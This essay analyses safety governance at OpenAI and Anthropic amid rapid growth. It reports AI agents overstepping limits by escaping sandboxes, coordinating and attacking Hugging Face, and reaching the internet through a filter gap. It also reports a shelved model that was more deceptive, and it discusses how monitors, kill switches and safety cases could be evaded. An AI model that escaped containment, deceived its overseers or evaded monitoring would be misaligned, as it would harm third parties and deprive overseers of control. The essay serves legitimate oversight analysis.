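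Competition explains the shorter tests better than growth does, because a shortage of testers probably wasn't the problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw 12 of them in three and a half years, or about one launch every three and a half months. If each model had needed six months of testing, OpenAI would have had to test about two at a time, which a company whose revenue was tripling every year could have paid for. But no number of testers could have done six months of testing in one week, and the launch date determined how many weeks they had.

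Growth is a more plausible cause of weakened oversight where the volume of work inside the company has exceeded what its staff can check. The independent evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its internal training runs when METR's tests began. OpenAI wrote the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every run of this kind for its most capable models.

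This was closer to Monzo's problem, controls designed for an earlier stage of the business, than to Coinbase's long queue of alerts. A few years ago, models could do so little that nobody needed to monitor them for misbehavior during training. The need arose because the technology advanced, but a company adding new kinds of work more slowly would have had more time to notice the gaps in its monitoring.

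The code that AI companies have to check is also growing much faster than their staff. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's production code goes through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold between November 2024 and September 2026. If engineers remained the same share of the staff, the company now produces roughly 45 times as much code as it did then. If the review team grew at the same rate as the company, each reviewer would have eight times as much code to read.

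In practice AI models have to do much of the reviewing, and like Starling's sanctions software, an automated reviewer can miss every case of a certain kind. Anthropic describes a worse problem in its prospectus. Its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a model with harmful tendencies could undermine the work meant to detect them. The company also warns that its models have become better at concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

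Slower growth would help address the first of these warnings, because people could check a larger share of what the models produce. It would do little about a model that hides its aims from a careful reviewer, because that problem comes from the technology and exists however fast a company grows.

Anthropic's financial controls will also get their outside check late. A newly listed company normally does not need an auditor's opinion on its controls until its second annual report. If Anthropic lists in late 2026, as it planned, investors will first see that opinion in early 2028. An "emerging growth company" can go up to five years without one, but Anthropic did not claim that status on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

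### Customers who broke the rules

Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic identified the violations only later.

This is probably the clearest sign of ordinary lag at either company. Revenue grew 13.5-fold in a year. If the work of checking customers grew as fast, a control team with a six-month hiring delay would cover only 27% of it. At the third quarter's slower growth rate, the team would cover 48%. Actual coverage is probably higher because software does most of this monitoring, but a company growing this fast has little time to learn what its new customers are doing.

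Competition may also account for much of it. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, writes that some outside experts suspect distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A rival doing this has good reason to disguise itself, so even a company that was barely growing would find it hard to catch.

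The percentage includes only the violations Anthropic found, so better detection would raise it. Many of these violations may be commercial and endanger no one. Still, Anthropic earned this money before it found the violations, so a company under pressure to grow has little reason to look harder.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated were in contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

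The agents' behaviour is a research problem, but an escape was among the most predictable failures in a test of hacking. OpenAI therefore had to prove that the isolation worked before the test began and stop the test if the isolation failed, neither of which required understanding the agents' motives. The isolation did fail, and hundreds of agents had joined in before anybody stopped them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." California sued the company in November over what it alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

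OpenAI tightened its security afterwards, but its defences soon failed again. Robinson described the second failure in an Atlantic essay, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 retells in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and a person ended the training run two and a half hours later.

In the terms used for the payments firm, OpenAI reviewed the case in time and recognised it but acted too late, so a better alarm would have made no difference in that episode. A compliance analyst who takes two and a half hours over an alert is fast, because a money launderer may need days to move the money. A hypothetical model that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 in that time. OpenAI needed either an alarm that stopped the run automatically or someone on duty with permission to stop it at once.

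Growth helps explain the break-in if it is measured by the number of agents rather than by revenue or headcount. A tester can follow what ten agents are doing, but nobody can read all the messages of 1,200. A company can multiply its agents in a few weeks without hiring anyone or gaining customers, so this kind of growth would not show up in its accounts. The technology matters at least as much, since a thousand copies of an older chatbot would not have attacked anyone. A listing explains very little. Competition may have hurried the people who built the test environment, but no known evidence links the break-in to a launch.

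In reply to Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These repairs are sensible, but an earlier set that OpenAI made after July did not hold.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic has had the same type of failure. It disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, Nolan reports. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson also pointed out that Anthropic had admitted to accidentally switching off one of its safeguards through a faulty configuration.

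Anthropic and OpenAI both let models out during security tests, which suggests a shared cause. If culture alone determined containment, Anthropic's tests should have been better contained, because the company has presented itself as the more careful one since its founding and many of its employees joined for that reason. One possible cause is the nature of the tests, which need a model that can attack computers and a realistic target. The other is speed, because both companies were adding staff and activity at similar rates.

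The faulty configuration needs no special explanation, since Starling and Coinbase Europe made similar mistakes. As in those cases, fast growth would mainly have increased the damage done before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's coming listing may even have improved its disclosure. Companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus can be sued, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to describe incidents that it might otherwise have mentioned only briefly or kept private. A yearly count of disclosed incidents would probably show a jump in 2026, with some of the increase due to fuller disclosure rather than a decline in safety.

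### Robinson and the youngest veterans

Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that after three and a half years he was one of the longest-serving people at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Headcount figures support his claim. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, shortly before he joined, and if all of them had stayed, they would make up less than 5% of a staff of 7,800.

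French-Owen had a similar experience sooner. He joined in May 2024 and after a little over a year was in "the top 30% by tenure," as Willison (2025) quotes him. That means about 900 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had been there longer than he had. The company had about 1,000 people when he arrived, so only around one in ten of them had left. The dilution that year came mostly from hiring rather than departures. Mitchell writes that French-Owen said the growth strained communication, reporting lines and hiring. He also called the company's central codebase "a bit of a dumping ground."

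OpenAI is thus heavily diluted by the measure used earlier, the share of recent arrivals. It is less clear how much this harms safety. In the Italian injury records, even a firm with mostly new staff had only a modestly higher accident rate. Tenure may also matter less in a field that changes this quickly, since someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023 had to relearn almost everything to test agents in 2026. But veterans still remember the original standards, and that memory is the best protection against normalisation of deviance.

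Robinson's main complaint, however, was that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air, running a nuclear reactor safely or keeping a financial system stable. Growth could not have diluted this experience, because OpenAI had none to begin with. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* reports that the company had about 150 employees in October 2020, nearly all of them researchers. Fast hiring could have solved the problem if the company had also hired a few hundred safety engineers from airlines and power stations.

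Robinson did not blame growth either. He described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and works by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He traced this habit to a belief, common across Silicon Valley, that people can always fix things later. He argued that this approach guarantees regular failures and that they get bigger as the models become more capable, which would make the same culture more dangerous over time.

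His evidence deserves weight because he wrote the safety reports and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. He also praised his former colleagues as clever people who try to make good choices, which makes a grudge seem less likely. But employees who decide to leave tend to remember what drove them out, and he worked mainly at one company. OpenAI told reporters that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

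### From Superalignment to Preparedness

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was less than a year old (*OpenAI 2024-2025*, 2026). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

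Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help meet its safety goals.

An AI safety researcher without computers is in much the same position as WorldCom's auditors without access to the accounts. Growth could explain the shortage, because ChatGPT had become enormously popular and chips used for safety research bring in no revenue, unlike those that serve customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, blamed OpenAI's troubles that spring on a culture that came out of "super-hyper-growth."

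The growth in staff came too late to be the cause, because OpenAI went from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in the year after the team ended. Another explanation is the dispute between Sutskever and Altman. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then stayed for six months in a reduced role after Altman returned. A team whose leader has just lost a fight with the chief executive would have trouble getting resources at any company. The dispute coincided with the demand for chips, and both probably mattered.

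Many later critics prefer the explanation that involves Altman. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 argued that OpenAI had abandoned its original mission as it grew, and that Altman had repeatedly set aside safety commitments he made in public. The magazine drew partly on notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. He was in a good position to know, but he also has an obvious interest in how people see his main rival.

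OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. It disbanded a team working on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and a small team called Mission Alignment in February 2026. A spokesperson described the second change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, which comes close to attributing the change to growth.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story, according to *OpenAI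 preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team, but that matters less than how the new arrangement affects the people in it.

One good argument for dividing the work by subject is that a biologist who sits with the researchers building a model will hear about a worrying result sooner than one in a separate department. Under the Three Lines Model, though, this moves second-line staff closer to the people they are meant to challenge. Someone must also still judge how risks combine. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and improving itself may be more dangerous than one would expect from either score alone, and two separate owners could each approve it. A head of safety with enough time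 and staff can prevent this, but if Jain has neither, dividing the work is a real loss.

The timing makes an IPO the most likely of the four explanations. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of an IPO, and companies tend to simplify their structure before selling shares. But OpenAI had been breaking up safety teams since 2024, long before an IPO was close, so the IPO may have affected only the timing of a change that would have happened anyway.

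About two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI shelved a major release when the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is better evidence about the safety staff's authority than any organisation chart. If the reorganisation had taken that authority away, we would expect the safety staff to have lost the next big argument over a launch.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Around the beginning of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying its own investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the public couldn't judge so drastic a step without knowing what sort of information was involved, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The dismissals may have been entirely justified,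 but they could still make other researchers more cautious about raising concerns. In 2024 Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI.

### What it costs Anthropic to stop

Anthropic has had fewer public disputes over its safety teams, but refusing a launch has become very expensive there too. Its revenue rose from about $7 million a day in the first half of 2025 to about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise sales by 5%, holding it back for 30 days would have cost about $10 million in the earlier period and about $275 million in the later one. Executives would be weighing the same evidence from a safety reviewer against about 27 times as much in lost sales.

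Anthropic has also committed to buying $637 billion of computing power, Fried reports, which is more than nine years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Many of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity the company uses, and many of its customers can leave at any time. A company in this position needs to keep growing to pay its bills. WorldCom's troubles became most dangerous when it could no longer deliver the growth it had promised, and Anthropic would face similar pressure if its sales stalled. The pressure is not immediate, because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

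Anthropic itself puts at least as much weight on competition. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its development alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. Similarly, Amodei thinks a slowdown is wise but too damaging for one company to undertake alone, and he has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) reports that he has described the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values as "just incredible."

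Some of Anthropic's staff think the company's values are losing influence. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril." Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that another researcher quit in September and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." In documents that investors read, Anthropic now lists as a business risk that employees who come to doubt its commitment to safety may lose morale or leave.

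### The slow-growing competitors

Google and Meta also build advanced AI, but neither is in hypergrowth. In 2025, revenue grew by about 15% at Alphabet, Google's parent, and by about 22% at Meta. Both companies went public long ago. If hypergrowth or going public were the main cause of weak safety work, these two should have much better safety records.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without its usual safety report and published a short one weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, of breaking its public commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had been through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Elon Musk's xAI, a much younger and faster-growing company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. The two companies are at opposite ends of the range of growth,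 yet both released models without safety reports within four months of each other, which points to competition as the cause.

Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved the rules when they should have rejected them. Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them. The company had many established reviewers, so lag and dilution are unlikely explanations.

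Comparing Google with OpenAI is less useful for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Google has run very large computer systems for more than 20 years, and its reliability and security teams are far older than OpenAI's. If Google contains its agents better, the reason could be that experience rather than its slower growth. A fairer comparison would track each company's agents, the staff who can stop them, and every escape, month by month. An AI company could compile those figures from its own logs.

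## Which safeguards carry over to AI companies

Some safeguards that lasted in banks and older technology firms will not suit AI companies, because AI companies differ in what they must check, how they can check it, how much harm one failure could do, and who can order them to stop.

### How AI companies differ from banks

Control work at a bank grows mainly with the number of customers. At an AI company it also grows with the number of AI agents and the computing power they use. A company can multiply both within days, but no company could hire people fast enough to read everything that 10,000 agents do. OpenAI put that many to work on a single mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

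Software safeguards can keep pace with a company's growth, but they cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they use. If OpenAI adds that computing power whenever it expands, its control capacity grows with almost no lag behind the work. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has said it will not bill customers for the monitoring, so the amount it could save by cutting back also grows as it expands.

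The monitors at AI companies are themselves AI. At OpenAI, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built much like the model it watches could have the same blind spots. A bank's monitoring software may be badly configured, but it doesn't carry this risk because it has nothing in common with the money launderers.

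Some of the possible harm is also irreversible. When Starling discovered that its sanctions software had been faulty for years, it could recheck old payments. No later check could retrieve a stolen copy of a dangerous model or undo a biological attack that a model had helped someone plan. This makes safeguards that respond to failures less useful. Google's error budget, for example, allows some failures before it stops releases. For disasters like these, the only sensible budget is zero, and stopping releases after the first one would be too late to prevent the harm.

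A bank needs a licence, so its supervisor has power over it before anything goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a licence to train a model, and no American regulator can cap their growth or place a monitor inside them, as BaFin did at N26.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Without a supervisor to stop it, an AI company has to be able to stop itself. OpenAI did so three times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

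In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many other research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure.

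Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, and that the framework had committed it to a pause once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and would need stronger safeguards. This is how a release gate should work, because OpenAI wrote the rule before it had Astra to protect.

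However, OpenAI announced alongside the pause that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The new version may well be stricter, but a company that can rewrite its standard while applying it can also loosen it. The framework already had one exception, as OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

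OpenAI stopped work again after the September escape that Robinson criticised, and did not resume training or evaluating its most capable models until October 1. On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule seems to have covered this alert, in which case staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

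In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than the whole product.

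On this evidence, OpenAI's release gate passes the survival test applied to other firms, because the company blocked something valuable after it had grown to thousands of employees. But all three decisions came within about three months of an embarrassing break-in, when a pause was easy to defend. A refusal in a year without such an incident, with a rival about to launch, would be stronger evidence.

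### Staged reviews and a faster stop

OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions routine. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in a sealed environment | Isolation and monitoring |
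| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Any work that customers give it | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Reviewing a model before internal use improves on a single check before launch, because a misbehaving model could damage OpenAI's own systems long before a customer sees it. But the July and September escapes happened in the research stage, before the first of these reviews. OpenAI says alignment is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm at that stage, so it relies on containing the model and stopping it quickly.

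OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to halt jobs. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. The hypothetical model that could take 900 actions during the September delay would manage only three or four in 35 seconds. It could still take 90 in the 15 minutes before the monitoring system detected a problem, so faster detection would now help more than a faster stop. OpenAI says a job also stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

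If Control Room breaks down, the models it covers also stop. This is a good design because it gives researchers a reason to keep the safeguard working, whereas at most firms a broken control makes work easier for the people it restrains.

OpenAI's leaders can weaken the company's safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the leaders can reject its advice.

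### Safety cases

A safety case would make bad decisions harder to hide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. The kind of deployment matters because a good argument for releasing a chatbot does little to show that it is safe to run a thousand copies of it as agents.

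The September escape shows how a safety case works. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Because OpenAI had written both down, it knew which part of its argument had failed and had a clear reason not to resume until it had fixed that part.

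An argument with several layers is only as good as its assumption that they fail separately. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping during a run, and monitoring misses 5% of escapes. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then

1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

But a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding detection. If monitoring misses half of the escapes by such models, the chance of an undetected escape rises to 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but a reviewer should ask for evidence on whether the models most able to escape are also harder to detect. A company that tests each layer separately will not have that evidence.

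In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. That would add a required check at the research stage. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also treats the foundations of AI safety cases as unsettled.

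In nuclear power, a regulator reads the safety case and can refuse permission. OpenAI writes its own safety case and needs no outside approval, so the executives who want a training run to continue can approve a weak one. Even so, a written case records what they accepted, which helps protect against the gradual lowering of standards that preceded the Challenger disaster.

### Boards that could overrule the executives

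Both companies have a body above the chief executive that could insist on a refusal.

In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above the company. OpenAI explained its August pause without mentioning the committee, and there is no public record of the committee forcing a delay that executives opposed. WorldCom's audit committee also had formal power, but it met for only a few hours a year and learned of the fraud very late. A safety committee needs enough time and its own source of information, and OpenAI could strengthen this one considerably by letting safety staff report to it directly.

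Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual. According to its prospectus, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Other employees get shares with votes only on limited matters.

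This protects Anthropic from one of the pressures of growth. If every outside investor wanted to drop a safety rule and forced a shareholder vote, the founders could outvote them 50.1% to 49.9%. But this works only if the founders want to keep the rule. Dyck and colleagues found that fraud was considerably more common at start-ups whose founders or executives controlled the board. At Anthropic, the trust's directors hold the board majority and could overrule the founders, so the protection depends on whether they would be willing to do so. The employees' shares are unlikely to help a safety researcher who has lost an argument over a launch.

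When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the stock market listing, the founders could block such a change but not make one alone. The trust has no public record of blocking anything, so its authority should count as untested. That does not mean it would fail, but Anthropic's supporters claim more for it than the evidence supports.

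### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has already changed an important safety commitment as it grew. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The policy also originally limited the company's own growth with a promise, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

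Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the promise. It instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports with some external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

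Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," which could make the world less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but this did not happen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

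Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They asked why any other company would keep such a promise if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic is right that if two companies are equally close to a dangerous capability and the more careful one stops, the less careful one gets there first. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise that a company keeps only while doing so is easy protects very little. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's theory of how it does good. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread from one company to another because talented people prefer to work at responsible companies. If that is right, a pause might spread too, at least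 among companies competing for the same researchers.

A written promise to pause was also a poor predictor of which company would do so. In August, OpenAI paused under its own framework, while Anthropic told reporters that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although it no longer had a written promise to pause, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If the delay holds back a model that would have raised sales by 5%, it will cost Anthropic about $385 million at its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic chose the delay and can end it without asking anyone, whereas Wells Fargo had to ask the Federal Reserve when it had a good reason to exceed its asset cap in 2020.

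### Evaluators and auditors from outside

Outside checkers could solve part of this problem by making it public when a company lowers its standards.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. This safeguard carries over well from finance. WorldCom's auditors found the fraud within weeks of gaining access to the journal entries, and an outsider who can read training logs has a similar advantage over one who sees only the finished model. Embedded evaluators can also watch the research stage, where the escapes happened.

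The best evidence so far that outside evaluators can improve safeguards at AI companies is that OpenAI extended its monitoring, despite the large computing bill, after METR found unmonitored training runs. METR's finding was not the only reason, because OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. METR also had no power to order OpenAI to stop anything. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave, though it would have to explain why.

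The White House has asked for something similar across the industry. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These steps put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Without standards like the accounting and auditing rules that let a financial auditor refuse a clean opinion, an auditor can offer only a view. These auditors also lack a protection that financial auditors of listed American companies have, which is that a company replacing its auditor must tell investors and disclose any serious disagreements. If the January standards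 included a similar rule, an AI company would find it harder to switch to a more agreeable auditor after a bad report.

The requirement for an internal safety team will probably change little by itself, since all the large AI developers among the six already have safety staff of some kind. American banks that had to appoint a risk officer after the financial crisis became no safer on average. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, it mattered more whether the officer had rank and pay to match the job, which a December deadline cannot ensure.

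### What California and Europe require

Two sets of legal rules make some commitments harder to abandon.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it sets no minimum for the people, money or computing power a company gives to safety.

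SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have required Anthropic to explain why it ended its promise to pause, which Anthropic did anyway, but would not have stopped the company from ending it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

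An early dispute shows how hard such a law is to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without extra safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that whether OpenAI had broken the law depended partly on the model's ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI disputed the allegation but has admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, rejected the suggestion that the framework was ambiguous. If companies can successfully defend themselves by arguing that their frameworks are vague, the law gives them a reason to write vague ones.

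The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the problems that growth causes more directly. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks and for providing independent assurance, much as in the Three Lines Model. They also agree that managers will give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received its promised share of computing power, would have had strong grounds for complaint under this rule. The code also covers risk culture, including whether staff can challenge decisions without retaliation.

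However, "enough" is a matter of judgement, and the penalties lag behind growth. The AI Act caps fines for makers of these models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On an estimated $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 would be about $135 million, less than it earned in an average day in the third quarter. This delay barely benefits a company that grows by 20% a year, but it removes most of the deterrent for one whose revenue grows more than tenfold.

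Both sets of rules also deal mainly with models that companies release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both, and the framework covers models used only internally if they might get around human oversight. The 2026 escapes arguably belong in that category. Neither law is known to have stopped a release.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Growth limits have the best record of any safeguard in the earlier cases, and the head of Anthropic now wants one for the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth in AI's abilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up," which applies the argument about lag to a whole industry.

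In November he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost much.

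They were probably right, because research continues during the wait with the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, then

setback per model = wait × (1 − 1/s)

With s at 1.5, a 60-day wait sets research back by 20 days and a 14-day wait by less than five. Over six generations of models, these delays add up to 120 and 28 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that the two waits would delay the point at which AI far surpasses people by 126 and 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

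Several critics want much longer delays. Häggström considers 14 days almost absurdly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is unworkable and would let authoritarian states get ahead. He and these critics disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control AI far more capable than people. Delays of a few months would be useful if that takes a year or two, but would hardly matter if it takes ten.

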